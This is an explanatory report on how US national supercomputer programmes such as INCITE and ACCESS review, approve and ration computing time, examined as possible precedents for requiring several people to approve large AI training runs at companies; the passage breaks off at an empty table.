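# Supercomputer allocation committees as precedents for approving compute use at AI companies

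## How national supercomputers are shared

A national supercomputer is a very large, government-funded computer shared by researchers from many institutions. Demand for these machines usually exceeds supply, so the centres that run them hold competitions for time. Committees judge the proposals, and each winning project receives an allocation, which is the right to use a set amount of computing on a particular machine for a fixed period. US agencies have roughly followed this process since the 1980s, and they now have detailed written rules on who may apply, who decides and what happens when a team uses too little or too much.

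Those rules are relevant to AI because a large training run, the long computation in which an AI model learns from data, is also a job on a shared machine. A scheduler, the software that queues jobs and sets their order, starts it much as it would start a climate simulation. Public centres already host this kind of work. The 2026 awards announced by the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility in Tennessee (OLCF, 2026) include projects to build foundation models (large, general-purpose AI models) for materials science and drug design. If one employee at a frontier AI company can start a very large run alone, that person could train a powerful model for a purpose nobody else has agreed to. Requiring several people to approve such a run before the scheduler will start it might prevent this. Supercomputing centres have long experience of approving large computations in advance, but their committees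 exist to ration a scarce resource and pick good science, not to stop a determined insider, so it is an open question how much of their practice would carry over.

### Why the machines are shared

Frontier, the largest machine at Oak Ridge, consists of 9,408 nodes. Each node is a computer with a 64-core processor and four accelerators, the chips that do most of the arithmetic. A fast network lets thousands of nodes work together on one problem. The unit for large awards is the node-hour, which is one node used for one hour. If every node ran nonstop for a year, Frontier would deliver about 82 million node-hours, but the real figure is lower because the machine sometimes stops for maintenance.

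For 2026, researchers sent 143 proposals to INCITE, the largest programme that allocates time on Frontier. They asked for more than 141 million node-hours across Frontier and two machines at Argonne National Laboratory. According to OLCF, 75 projects received time.

The Department of Energy (DOE) expects a large part of the Frontier supercomputer's use to come from capability jobs, which each occupy about 20% or more of the machine at once. Giving every research group a small permanent share would remove the scarcity of access, but it would also prevent the large jobs the machine was built to run. Groups therefore take turns using large parts of the machine, and somebody has to decide whose turn it is.

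### One job, from submission to completion

Researchers get access to Frontier through a project, which has an identifier, a list of members and an allocation. The principal investigator (PI) leads the project and is responsible for its use of the machine. The PI must approve every user account on the project and must also apply for their own, as OLCF's *New to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility?* explains. Members get whatever access their project has. They lose it when they leave or the project ends, unless another project gives them the same access, according to OLCF's *Best Practices 2025* (2025).

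In an example from OLCF's *Frontier User Guide*, a member of project ABC123 wants to run a simulation on 1,024 nodes for up to an hour. The researcher logs in to a login node, a shared computer for editing and compiling programs, and writes a batch script. This short text file specifies the project whose allocation the job will use, the number of nodes, the maximum run time and the commands to run. The researcher then submits the script with one command to Slurm, Frontier's scheduler.

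Slurm is free, open-source software that many research centres use. *Slurm Overview*, from Virginia Tech's research computing group (ARC), lists Slurm's main functions as managing the machine's resources, scheduling work on them and accounting for what each user and group uses. On Frontier, a new job waits in the queue as "pending". Once enough nodes are free and no higher-priority job is ahead of it, Slurm assigns the nodes and marks the job "running". When the program finishes, the nodes become available to other jobs.

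The charge follows from a simple formula:

node-hours = nodes requested × (end time − start time)

If the simulation finishes in half an hour, OLCF charges the project 1,024 × 0.5 = 512 node-hours, even though the researcher asked for a full hour. OLCF doesn't charge for time in the queue, but it does charge for every node the project requested, including any whose processors sat mostly idle, and for jobs that crash because of a bug in the project's own code. The 512 node-hours go onto the project's charge account, the scheduler's record of its usage. OLCF updates the usage figures daily, and any project member can look them up.

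People judge a project as a whole months before a given job runs, and the scheduler then applies the limits that follow from that judgement. The centre's staff don't normally read the job's script or approve the job. This is an important gap in the precedent for a company that wants several people to approve one particular training run.

### Eligibility, approval, allocation and priority

Before the simulation can run, someone has to settle four things that are easy to confuse.

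INCITE accepts a wide range of applicants. Neither citizenship nor source of funding counts for or against an applicant, and companies may compete alongside universities (INCITE, 2024). NERSC, the DOE computing centre at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, is more restrictive because proposals must support the mission of DOE's Office of Science.

Approval determines whether a project may use the machine at all, and allocation determines how much time it gets. NERSC handles these as separate steps. According to its *ERCAP and Iris Guide for DOE Allocation Managers*, a DOE manager reads the request and clicks "Approve" or "Reject", giving reasons for a rejection. The manager then enters the number of hours as a separate task, and the request goes back to NERSC for final approval and set-up. A project can therefore be approved and still get far less time than it asked for. This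 is common under oversubscription, when requests exceed the computing time available. INCITE may then give even its top-ranked proposals less time than they requested so that more of them receive a useful amount.

Priority determines when a job runs. A project with a million unused node-hours may still have to wait, because other projects have allocations too. On Frontier, priority depends mainly on how long a job has waited, and very large jobs are credited with extra waiting time. OLCF also gives high priority to INCITE projects and medium priority to the small projects that its director approves.

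Allocation and priority are not always distinct. At Oak Ridge, a project that has spent its whole allocation may keep running jobs, but at a much lower priority. NERSC is stricter. Users can no longer charge work to an account once it is empty, according to NERSC's *Allocations Overview and Eligibility*. An allocation therefore affects a project's priority at Oak Ridge, while at NERSC it is closer to permission to run jobs.

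### The main programmes

Three programmes share the time on DOE's "leadership" machines, the most powerful systems it opens to outside researchers. INCITE usually gets 60%, ALCC 30% and the directors of the centres 10%.

The largest allocation program is INCITE (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment). For 2027 it offers up to 60% of the available node-hours on Frontier and on Aurora, Argonne's largest machine (OLCF, *DOE's INCITE program seeks proposals for 2027 to advance science and engineering*, 2026). It calls for proposals once a year. INCITE expects most awards to fall between 500,000 and 2 million node-hours on each machine, equivalent to using all of Frontier for between two and nine days. One biology project won 1,228,800 node-hours on Frontier for 2026 to study a protein on the surface of HIV. Outside scientists judge each proposal's merit, and computing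 staff judge whether its code is ready for the machine.

The ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC) is named after Advanced Scientific Computing Research, the DOE office that oversees the machines. DOE Office of Science's *Call for Proposals* gives it 10% to 30% of each machine, rather than a fixed 30%. For the year from July 2026, that came to an estimated 20 million node-hours on Frontier and 16 million on Aurora. The centres run INCITE, but DOE officials choose the ALCC projects, after outside peer review. They look for work close to the department's mission, work that brings in new users, and responses to national emergencies. An early example, which DOE Office of Science (2009) cited in a presentation, was storm-surge modelling for the US Army Corps of Engineers after Hurricane Katrina.

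The directors of the two centres control about 10% of the time on each leadership machine, known as Director's Discretionary time. Researchers can apply for it at any time. Many use it to adapt a program to the machine and collect the performance data that a competitive INCITE proposal needs. The awards are small, typically 15,000 to 20,000 node-hours on Frontier, or about two hours of the whole machine. At Oak Ridge, a council and independent referees still review every request.

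NERSC, the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center, serves far more projects, and DOE programme managers make most of the decisions there. They award 80% of its computing time, 10% goes through ALCC, and the centre's director controls the other 10%. Each Office of Science programme, such as fusion energy or high energy physics, has its own pool of hours, and NERSC sends each mission-science proposal to the programme the applicant chose. The DOE Office of Science's *Accessing ASCR Facilities* gives older figures for comparison. In 2015, NERSC's programme made 634 awards averaging 3.8 million core-hours (an older unit, equal to one processor core for one hour), while INCITE made 56 averaging 104 million.

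ACCESS, the National Science Foundation's programme, covers machines at many separate centres. It replaced XSEDE, which dated from 2011, on 1 September 2022. The main change was to make applying easier for projects with smaller needs. Johnson's *ACCESS Allocation Opportunities* told researchers at the launch that many projects that had to write a full proposal every year under XSEDE could now use a shorter route. Projects receive ACCESS Credits, a common unit that they exchange for time on particular machines. The programme's current awards end on 30 April 2027, and the foundation intends to pay for the essential parts for one further year while it moves ACCESS to a new awardee, according to ACCESS's *NSF ACO Meeting Agenda & Summary* (2026).

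### How the programmes developed

According to XSEDE's manual for its reviewers (2018), the National Science Foundation has used merit review to allocate supercomputer time since its supercomputer centres started in the mid-1980s, and some of the review procedures were almost thirty years old. By 2018 the reviewing body had about 40 volunteer experts, most of them academics, who met every quarter. Its charter set the goal of getting the greatest possible scientific impact from the machines, within limits on cost and reviewers' time.

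DOE's system took shape in 2004. That May, a federal task force recommended that the government build a few world-class machines, open them to all researchers and reserve substantial time on them for a small number of demanding projects. DOE started INCITE the same year with 10% of the Office of Science's high-end computing. In November, the U.S. Congress' *Department of Energy High-End Computing Revitalization Act of 2004* (2004) required the Secretary of Energy to give researchers from industry, universities, national laboratories and other federal agencies access to the leadership machines on a "competitive, merit-reviewed basis". That requirement is still law, and in 2018 Congress added a similar one for exascale computers, the generation that includes Frontier and Aurora, according to the U.S. Code's *Department of Energy high-end computing research and development program* section.

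The Act set no percentages, and DOE has changed its own more than once. Its first plan for the leadership machines, in the Office of Science's *Allocation Procedure for Leadership Computing Systems*, gave INCITE at least 80%, with up to 10% for the office's Director to meet unforeseen needs and up to 10% for the head of each centre. By March 2009 DOE was describing INCITE's share as 60% to 85%, with 5% to 30% for the new ALCC programme. Under the early procedure the Director also had the final say on INCITE's awards, but a committee of managers from the two centres now makes the selection.

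## How INCITE decides which projects get time

An INCITE proposal first goes through the scientific and technical reviews. Managers from Oak Ridge and Argonne then combine the results, choose the projects and decide how much time each gets. DOE can still refuse a project.

### What applicants submit

The core of a new proposal is a narrative of at most 15 pages. INCITE's *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors* suggest about four pages on why the research matters, six on its objectives and methods, and five on the computing. Applicants also submit a one-page summary, a management plan, short biographies of the lead researchers and a table of milestones.

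The milestone table ties the request for time to specific pieces of work. For each milestone, the team lists the machine, node-hours, storage, software, tasks, expected dates and anything that has to happen first. For example, a team that wants a million node-hours for fusion research must show which simulations will use them. Programme manager Berrill, with Bykov and Ghadar, warns applicants in *2027 INCITE Proposal Writing Webinar* that INCITE won't accept a proposal for review without this table.

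Applicants also need benchmarks, which measure how well their program runs on different numbers of nodes. Two types are common. In a strong-scaling test, the team keeps the problem the same size and adds nodes, so doubling the nodes would ideally halve the running time. In a weak-scaling test, the problem grows along with the number of nodes, and the running time would ideally stay the same. INCITE asks for results from the program the team will actually use, including the time it spends reading and writing data.

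AI projects have to provide similar evidence. If a team says training will work better at a larger scale, INCITE asks it to justify the scientific value of the improvement and, where necessary, explain how it will handle the difficulties of training at that scale. Reviewers therefore see a fairly specific plan for a large training run before the project gets any INCITE time.

Companies that want to keep their results private can apply, but they pay the full cost of the computing and go through the same peer review as everyone else. INCITE doesn't allow trade secrets in the online proposal, so a company that thinks reviewers need to see some must arrange it with the programme manager at least a month before the deadline. The reviewers, who may include people from other companies, all sign a standard non-disclosure agreement.

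Programme staff can stop a proposal at this first stage by returning it without review if it breaks the submission rules.

### Peer review

INCITE's manager sets up review panels for different fields, such as materials science or computational biology. One primary and two secondary reviewers read each proposal. The panel then meets in person to discuss every proposal and settle the ratings and rankings. The reviewers come from universities, national laboratories and industry. Typically 10–15% of them work outside the United States, and at least half hold senior positions, such as department head or fellow of a scientific society.

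INCITE's questionnaire for the 2027 round asks the reviewers about four things:

- **The research.** What important problem does it address, how likely is it to produce a high-impact advance, and how does it compare with other work in the field?
- **The method.** Will the approach lead to valid conclusions, does it use the most suitable algorithms, and are the milestones clear?
- **The team.** How well qualified are its members, and does it still have to hire people?
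- **The request.** Does the work need such a large machine, and has the PI estimated the node-hours sensibly?

Each reviewer also gives an overall rating of Excellent, Very Good, Good or Poor. "Good", the second-lowest rating, describes a project with moderate impact and methods that are adequate but not ideal.

Applicants don't learn who reviewed their work, but reviewers know who the applicants are because they need to judge the team. Panel members sign conflict-of-interest forms and must report any conflict with a proposal in their panel. A reviewer with a conflict takes no part in discussing or rating that proposal.

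A low ranking from the panel usually ends a proposal's chances, because the awards committee works from the panel's list. But the panel can't award time, and no individual reviewer has a veto under the rules. One reviewer's serious objection goes into the discussion and the ratings along with everyone else's views.

### Technical assessment

At least one specialist from each of the two centres also reads every proposal. These specialists look at the benchmarks, the computing plan and the staffing, and can send the PI questions about anything unclear. They also ask whether the project needs a leadership machine. A project may qualify because it will run capability jobs, handles unusually large amounts of data, or depends on a feature of the machine, such as its memory. If a smaller computer could do the work in a reasonable time, that counts against the proposal however good the science is.

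INCITE gives its technical assessors five ratings to choose from:

| Rating | When the project could compute efficiently |
|---|---|
| Ready | Immediately |
| Mostly Ready | Within one month |
| Approaching Ready | In less than three months |
| Less Than Ready or Aspects Not Appropriate | In six months at the earliest |
| Not Ready or Not Appropriate | No clear prospect, or no need for an INCITE machine |

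INCITE first uses peer review to find the proposals with the highest potential impact, then uses the technical assessment to check whether those projects are ready. A good technical rating never earns an award on its own, so a team with decent code and a better research question will beat a team with superb code.

A poor technical rating can stop a strong scientific proposal, though often only temporarily. INCITE may suggest a small Director's Discretionary award so that the team can prepare its code and apply again. But Julia White, then INCITE's manager, told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that exciting projects that hadn't shown they were ready might still get time, along with extra help from staff.

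Other supercomputing centres also keep technical and scientific reviews separate. Between 2009 and 2011, representatives of centres in several countries compared their methods in a project called HPCWorld. *The results of HPCWorld* (White, 2012) reports their recommendation that technical reviewers consider only technical matters and generally give a yes-or-no answer before the scientific review begins. INCITE also separates the two reviews but uses graded ratings, which leave its committee more room for judgement.

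### The awards committee and DOE

The awards committee consists of the directors of the two centres, their directors of science, INCITE's manager and other senior managers. It starts with the panels' ranked list of projects and considers whether the top ones are ready. It doesn't have to follow the ranking exactly. INCITE's policies from December 2024 allow "additional considerations", such as encouraging use of the machines by underrepresented communities. The committee also commits 10% of the time to researchers who are within ten years of their doctorate and have never led an INCITE project. Their proposals go through the same two reviews as all the others.

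The committee then fits the awards to the available time. It asks how much time each top-ranked project would need to achieve something scientifically significant, and it may cut the request to that amount. White said requests are typically cut because technical reviewers think the team could reach its goals in fewer hours with more efficient code, or because peer reviewers find some parts of the proposal more compelling than others. For example, if a team asks for 1.5 million node-hours to reach three milestones, the committee might give it enough for the best two. INCITE's committee decides on cuts case by case, whereas ACCESS relies partly on a formula.

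Staff time also limits the number of awards. Each INCITE project gets a consultant, usually with a PhD, who helps the team use the machine, and each consultant normally covers four or five projects. If INCITE spread the node-hours over many small awards, the consultants would have more projects than they could support properly.

Finally, according to Berrill and colleagues, all projects are subject to DOE approval. INCITE has published little about what this involves. Under its policies, the programme manager's duties include briefing DOE on the awards, but the policies give no criteria for DOE to refuse a project. Poor fit with DOE's own mission is presumably not a reason, since INCITE tells applicants that their research doesn't have to match it. The public rules don't make clear whether the approval is a formality or a real check. This is unfortunate for anyone looking for a precedent,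 because DOE's approval is the only step after the scientific and technical judgements at which someone outside the two centres can reject a project.

### The 2026 round

INCITE received 142 proposals for 2026 and made 75 awards, according to Berrill and colleagues. The awards went to 56 of the 122 new proposals (46%) and 19 of the 20 renewal requests. The programme used 109 peer reviewers and classed 88% of the proposals as meritorious.

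The public announcement by INCITE (2025) gives slightly higher figures than the slides, with 143 proposals and 14 awards to early-career researchers instead of 13. Neither document explains the differences, which are too small to matter here.

The table shows how much time applicants requested on each machine and how much they received. Oversubscription is the time requested divided by the time received. Some projects received time on more than one machine. INCITE has dropped Polaris, a smaller computer at Argonne, for 2027.

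| Machine | Node-hours requested | Node-hours awarded | Oversubscription | Projects | Median award |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 82 million | 37 million | 2.2 times | 50 | 700,000 |
| Aurora | 53 million | 29.3 million | 1.8 times | 37 | 780,000 |
| Polaris | 6.9 million | 2.45 million | 2.8 times | 15 | 150,000 |

If 88% of the 142 proposals were meritorious, that makes about 125, but only 75 projects received time. At least 50 meritorious proposals therefore got nothing, and they made up roughly three-quarters of the 67 that INCITE turned down. Some of those 50 may have failed the technical assessment, and the slides don't give a breakdown. Even so, most of the refusals seem to reflect a shortage of machine time rather than a finding that the work shouldn't be done. White made a similar point in the interview, saying the committee was "just looking at the top of the top".

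The standard for approval also changes with supply and demand, so a proposal that just missed out in one year might have won time unchanged in another. INCITE approved only 3 of 52 proposals in 2004, when applicants asked for 26 times as much computing as it awarded. For 2014, it accepted 36% of new proposals. In 2022, before Frontier was available, the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility reported 51 awards from 121 proposals, or 42% including renewals. The rate for 2026 on the same basis was 53%.

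Applications for 2027 closed in June 2026. INCITE planned to announce its decisions in early November, and the awards start on 1 February 2027. As of early December 2026, INCITE does not appear to have published a list of winners.

### Annual review of longer projects

An INCITE award can last up to three years, but the team has to apply for renewal every year. Peer reviewers then check whether the project has met its milestones, whether it is on track for the next ones and whether its scope has changed. Technical reviewers look at progress on the computing side. INCITE's *Proposal renewal instructions* tell teams to discuss any significant change of scope with the programme manager before they apply.

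This review is the main point at which scientists outside the project compare a team's work with what it proposed. INCITE says it has declined some renewals, often because the scope had changed so much that the project no longer met INCITE's criteria, or because the team had made too little progress. The centres can also use pullback to take time away from slow projects during the year.

Refusals are rare, however. INCITE renewed 19 of 20 projects for 2026, and 91% for 2014. This could mean that the review is lenient, or that the first competition picks teams that usually deliver. A PI also needs approval from INCITE's manager before applying for renewal, so the success rate leaves out any projects that didn't get that approval.

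### The 2008 criticism and the right to appeal

In April 2008, when INCITE was about four years old, a six-member panel led by Marsha Berger of New York University examined how the programme made decisions. The panel read a selection of successful and unsuccessful proposals, interviewed DOE staff and the centres' directors, and collected comments from users. Its findings are in the Advanced Scientific Computing Advisory Committee's *Committee of Visitors INCITE Report* (2008).

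The visitors found no evidence of unfair outcomes, but they thought the process lacked transparency, and some applicants questioned its decisions. INCITE used review panels for biology, climate and combustion but collected reviews by mail in other fields, which made the scores hard to compare. DOE's science offices also ranked the proposals relevant to their own programmes, but other proposals received little equivalent input. The programme manager then had to weigh all this with considerable discretion and few documented steps.

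The visitors also criticized the technical reviews, calling them "rather perfunctory" and objecting that a choice between ready and not ready was too crude. INCITE had given time to some industrial projects that didn't appear ready because their impact might be high. It had also renewed some projects that had achieved very little in the previous year. At the time, renewals went through only a technical review.

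INCITE has changed in most of the ways the visitors wanted. It uses peer-review panels across all fields, publishes the reviewers' questions and has five levels of technical readiness. Renewals now go through peer review. Applicants receive at least three peer-review reports and two technical reports with the decision. They still don't see the panel's ratings or rankings, so unsuccessful applicants can read the criticisms but don't learn how close they came to winning time.

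The visitors also called for an appeals process, which INCITE didn't have in 2008. They thought it would help applicants understand decisions and give the programme useful feedback on its reviews. INCITE now accepts appeals, but only over procedural or clerical errors, such as mishandling a document, and not on the argument that the reviewers underrated the science. The HPCWorld group had recommended a broader process that let applicants ask the reviewers to reconsider.

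The narrow rule has a practical reason. INCITE gives out all its time when it announces the awards, so a successful appellant has to wait until more becomes available. Reopening the scientific rankings could produce many more such claims than the programme could satisfy. HPCWorld's list of practical problems included where the time for a successful appeal should come from.

### Whether review scores predict results

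The 2008 visitors recommended that DOE check whether INCITE was choosing projects well by collecting data on them and having a new panel assess, after about five years, what the awards had achieved. They warned that publications alone would be a poor measure, because papers often appear long after the computing ends and their importance can take years to become clear.

No public study seems to have compared INCITE's review scores with its projects' later results. Research on similar competitions is only moderately encouraging about whether such scores predict results.

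*LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) offers the closest comparison. It studies a research facility that, like a supercomputing centre, shares scarce time among outside scientists, and compares each proposal's ranking with the publications that later came from it. If the rankings predicted output well, the proposals that led to no publications should have clustered near the bottom. Neither the human rankings nor the rankings produced with an AI model clearly separated these proposals from the rest. But a count of papers is a crude measure, and a proposal can deserve its high rank and still fail.

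Reviewers also disagree. ALMA, a large radio telescope in Chile, asks reviewers to rank sets of ten proposals. *Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 Distributed Peer Review Process* (2022) used simulations to find out why the same proposal received such different ranks. Part of the variation arose because each reviewer saw only a small selection of proposals, but most came from real differences of opinion about scientific merit. Reviewers agreed slightly more on the strongest and weakest proposals.

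Studies of research grants point to a similar conclusion. *A Meta-evaluation of Scientific Research Proposals* (Bornmann, Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar, 2009) examined 1,339 applications to two funding agencies in the life sciences and social sciences. Successful applicants did better on average than unsuccessful ones, but the most distinguished unsuccessful applicants had a higher citation impact than the successful group. This suggests that the agencies missed some very good researchers. It doesn't mean they chose at random, because it compares the best of one group with the whole of the other.

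Peer review can probably separate strong proposals from weak ones, but it is much less reliable among proposals of similar quality. INCITE must often choose between such proposals, because it considers most of its proposals meritorious and can fund only about half. Some of those choices would likely have gone the other way with different reviewers.

### Merit and permissibility

INCITE's peer-review and technical questionnaires have no question about whether the work could be dangerous, or whether anyone should do it at all. An AI company that wants several people to approve a training run would need them to answer that. INCITE's closest question is about the project's "broader impact", and its only guidance there is that companies can include economic or strategic benefits. A reviewer could raise a concern about harm in that answer, but the rating scale doesn't cover it.

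INCITE users can't put classified information, personally identifiable information or information about developing nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on the machines. These limits come from federal law and the centres' security plans, and they apply however good the science is. But they mostly concern types of data, so a project to train a model with dangerous abilities on ordinary public data might not fall under any of them.

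INCITE's committee mainly needs to rank proposals, while an AI company's approvers would need a fixed standard that a run has to meet. If Frontier had twice as many node-hours, INCITE could approve many of the proposals it now turns down, and this would be a good outcome, but having more chips shouldn't change a judgement that a training run is too dangerous.

When INCITE's reviewers disagree about a project's value, they can reasonably discuss their views and settle on a ranking, because a mistake usually means that a good project loses out to a slightly worse one. But if one of three reviewers notices a serious danger in an AI training run and the other two see none, a combined rating could hide the most important point in the reviews. Approval rules meant to prevent harm would have to specify what happens after a single objection, and INCITE's rules offer no model for this.

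## How ACCESS matches scrutiny to the size of the request

ACCESS, the National Science Foundation (NSF) programme that replaced XSEDE, requires more evidence and more expert reviewers for larger computing requests. It does this because it serves a much wider range of people than INCITE, from graduate students testing a program to large groups that need a supercomputer all year. INCITE puts every new proposal through the same two reviews, whether the team wants half a million node-hours or two million.

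ACCESS applies the same criteria to requests of every size. It considers whether the methods suit the research question, whether the planned computations are necessary and sufficient to answer it, and whether the team will use the machines efficiently. It also checks that the request fits the purpose and scale of any grant supporting the work. A student who wants a small amount can address these criteria in a short summary, while a large group has to support its answers with performance data.

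If a project has a grant that went through merit review at NSF or another funder, ACCESS's reviewers accept the science and concentrate on the computing. They judge the scientific merit themselves only when there is no such grant. This saves a lot of work, but it means that for most large projects the funder, rather than ACCESS, decides whether the research is worth doing.

The case for graduated review is that other researchers lose very little when a weak project gets a small award, and a panel of experts would probably use more resources than it saved. The size of a request is a good measure of risk here because the main risk is waste. It would be a less reliable measure of how dangerous an AI project is, since adapting an existing model can take far less computing than training one from scratch.

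### The four project types

Explore, Discover and Accelerate projects receive ACCESS Credits, which they exchange for machine time, while Maximize projects receive time on specific machines directly. The table, based on ACCESS's *Project Types*, shows the main differences.

| Project type | Limit | Main document | Review | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | 400,000 credits | Short overview | Check of eligibility and suitability | Any time |
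| Discover | 1.5 million credits | 1 page | Check of eligibility and suitability | Any time |
| Accelerate | 3 million credits | 3 pages | Merit review by experts | Any time |
| Maximize | No general limit | 10 pages | Merit review by experts, with a panel meeting | Every six months |

An Explore applicant sends a CV and a summary of the planned work. Graduate students also need a signed letter from their advisor. Discover applicants add a one-page description of the project's objectives and the kind of machines it needs. At both levels, ACCESS mainly confirms that the applicant is eligible and that the machines suit the work, so no panel examines the research plan.

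Experts first review requests at the Accelerate level. ACCESS's *Prepare Requests* tells applicants to estimate how much computing they need, break that total down by computation and describe the team's experience. Members of the ACCESS Allocations Review Committee, who are volunteers from universities, laboratories and companies, then review the request. They can recommend the credits requested or a smaller Discover award.

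A Maximize request is much closer to an INCITE proposal. The applicant must send a ten-page main document and a separate document of up to five pages with timings and scaling data. Reviewers can reject the request if it lacks performance data or doesn't describe the team's other computing resources, such as campus machines or an INCITE award. Resource providers may set their own upper limits. The next application period runs from 15 December 2026 to 31 January 2027, and the panel meets on 8 March to consider awards that start on 1 April and normally last 12 months.

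XSEDE published more detail on how the number of reviewers grew with the size of the request. Under its procedures (XSEDE, 2019), two staff specialists typically handled requests below about 1 million core-hours, without a panel discussion. Medium-sized requests went to separate meetings for different fields. Requests for 10 million core-hours or more typically had three to five reviewers, and the whole committee discussed them. It did so at the start of the day, which helped reviewers apply a consistent standard to the other requests.

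The credit limits cover the whole life of a project, which can be as long as the grant that supports it. Researchers who run a Discover project on a three-year grant therefore have to make 1.5 million credits last all three years, or apply to move up to a larger project type.

### From credits to machine time

After winning credits, a researcher must still exchange them for time on a machine, and ACCESS has three safeguards at this point. It releases only half the credits at first, lets the resource provider accept or decline each exchange, and doesn't allow anyone to move credits between projects.

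In a hypothetical example with made-up exchange rates, the PI of a Discover project on battery materials submits the one-page description and receives 750,000 credits, half of the Discover limit. She wants to use graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that also do most of the computation in AI training. One centre's rate is 50 credits per GPU-hour, so she asks to exchange 500,000 credits for 10,000 GPU-hours.

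The centre agrees that the work suits its machine but has few GPU-hours to spare. It accepts 300,000 credits and gives her 6,000 GPU-hours, which leaves her with 450,000. She exchanges the remaining credits at a second centre for 450,000 core-hours, at one credit each.

Before she makes that second exchange, a colleague who leads a different project runs out of credits and asks for 100,000 of hers. She can't transfer them, so the colleague has to ask ACCESS for more and explain why.

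Once the PI has used most of her time, she writes a progress report of up to three pages. It describes the work so far, how she used the machines, any publications on the way and her plans for the rest. If ACCESS approves, she receives the other 750,000 credits, but she still needs a provider to accept each new exchange.

If 1.5 million credits aren't enough, she can apply to upgrade to an Accelerate project. ACCESS counts the credits she has already used toward the new limit, so her total limit becomes 3 million credits rather than 4.5 million.

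The progress report is useful when a project consists of many separate computations, as this one does, because ACCESS can compare the early work with the plan before it commits the rest of the credits. The report offers less protection against a single bad computation, which might fit within the first half of the credits. It also relies on the PI's own account of what happened.

The provider's decision is the closest thing in ACCESS to approval by several people, because ACCESS and the provider must both agree before a project can use the machine. A provider can decline if the project falls outside the machine's recommended use, the machine can't run the software, or the researchers don't meet the provider's own eligibility rules. These reasons are mostly practical, but an AI company could let a second approver refuse for safety reasons.

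Providers also influence demand through the exchange rates they set for credits, which *ACCESS* (Boerner, Deems and colleagues, 2023) describes as a "universal currency". The paper describes a planned pilot in which providers could change their rates in response to demand or offer temporary "sales".

The ban on transfers keeps an award attached to the work that ACCESS approved. Within a project, the PI can still move unused time from one machine to another, at the standard exchange rate and with the provider's agreement, and add eligible collaborators as users.

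### Preventing split requests

Graduated review gives researchers a reason to split large requests into small ones. A group that needs 2.4 million credits must write a three-page plan and undergo expert review if it requests them as one Accelerate project. If the group could instead open six Explore projects of 400,000 credits each, it would submit only six short overviews, and no expert would review the whole plan.

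ACCESS prevents researchers from splitting a large request into smaller ones to avoid stricter review, mainly by tying projects to grants. A PI can have one project for each merit-reviewed grant, or combine similar work from several grants in one project. A PI without such a grant has to put all their research into a single project. The total for any one grant can't exceed 3 million credits without a Maximize request. Researchers who collaborate closely, for example on a set of linked NSF grants, are supposed to submit one joint request.

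There are a few exceptions:

- A PI can have a separate project for a science gateway, a service through which other researchers use the machines.
- Teachers can open any number of projects for classes and training.
- The review panel can advise a PI to divide a proposal that contains several distinct lines of work.

The exception for panel advice carries little risk because the reviewers have already seen the whole request. Classroom projects are easier to abuse in principle, but ACCESS ties their length to that of the course.

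Grants work well as a unit because winning another grant is much harder than thinking up another project title. Still, a PI with four grants could hold four Accelerate projects, with a combined limit of 12 million credits, and never face a Maximize review. ACCESS seems to accept this, presumably because funders have reviewed the science behind each project.

The rule is weaker against a group than against one person. Graduate students can lead Discover projects, so five students in the same laboratory might have a combined limit of 7.5 million credits. If all five are working on one project, someone at ACCESS has to notice the connection. The forms help a little, because students generally have to list their advisor as a co-PI, so the same name would appear on all five requests. An AI company would also need a way to connect jobs that different employees submit for the same model.

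Canada's national programme limits applications by person instead of by grant. Under the Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *RAC application guide*, a PI can lead only one research-group application at a time but can join others as a co-PI or collaborator. The guide also bans "departmental" applications, in which several professors put unrelated work into one request. Bundling projects can undermine review, as splitting them can, because reviewers may have trouble judging a weak project submitted with several strong ones.

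### Conflicts of interest

The people best able to review a large computation often want time on the same machines. ACCESS lets its own users serve on the review committee, but a member can't review a request from their own institution, from a thesis student or advisor of the past ten years, or from anyone they have worked and published with in the past four. Family ties, business partnerships and close friendships also count as conflicts of interest. A member with a conflict can't see the request's documents or reviews and has to leave the room when the panel discusses it.

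Committee members who have their own Maximize request in the current round do not attend the meeting. If they left the room only for their own request, they could still argue against the others to leave more computing time for themselves. In Canada, a reviewer who has applied to their own committee has a conflict of interest only with that application.

Staff from the resource providers can attend ACCESS's meetings to answer questions about their machines. They aren't supposed to take sides, and the chair can ask them to leave if they join the panel's deliberations.

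A company that copied the rule on shared institutions would disqualify all its employees as reviewers. It would have to define conflicts more narrowly, perhaps by team or reporting line, or bring in outside reviewers.

### Cutting awards to fit supply

Maximize reviewers judge each request on its merits and recommend an amount as if there were enough computing time for everyone. ACCESS staff and the resource providers deal with any shortage afterwards. INCITE's awards committee, by contrast, chooses projects and cuts their awards in the same process.

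XSEDE's *XRAC Reviewer Manual* shows that the earlier programme kept the two steps apart by withholding the total demand for each machine until reviewers had finished their individual reviews. The separation was incomplete, because the manual also told reviewers that requests for busy machines typically faced closer scrutiny of their efficiency. XSEDE reported the total of all recommendations to NSF, so NSF could see how much computing the good projects needed as well as how much the centres had available.

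When the recommended awards add up to more than the supply, staff use a process called reconciliation. At XSEDE, staff and providers first moved awards to less busy machines where the projects could run equally well, until similar machines were about equally overbooked. They then used a spreadsheet formula to reduce the awards.

The formula combined a general cut, a preference for NSF-funded work and an adjustment that reduced large awards more than small ones. Without the size adjustment, the version for severe shortages was:

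award = (1 − G) × (N + 0.5 × O)

N is the part of the recommended amount that NSF funding supports, and O is the part that other funders support. G is the general cut, which staff adjusted until the awards fit the available supply. Suppose the panel recommends 1 million core-hours for each of two projects and the general cut is 40%. A project with only NSF funding would get 600,000 core-hours, and one with no NSF funding would get 300,000. The size adjustment would then reduce both.

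The preference for NSF-funded work presumably exists because NSF pays for many of the machines and wants its own grantees to be able to finish their work. It doesn't depend on the quality of the request. ACCESS has kept this preference and still cuts large awards more than small ones, though its policies don't give any numbers.

XSEDE didn't apply the formula to very small awards. Reviewers could also recommend an exemption if they had already cut a request so far that a further cut would leave the team unable to achieve any of its objectives.

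The size of a cut might depend on the size of the award. Suppose a panel recommends a total of 1 million node-hours for three projects, but only 650,000 are available. A proportional cut gives every project 65% of its recommendation. A progressive cut might give each project its first 100,000 node-hours in full and half of anything above that. These numbers are invented, and the progressive rule is simpler than the real formula.

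| Recommended | After a proportional cut | After a progressive cut |
|---|---|---|
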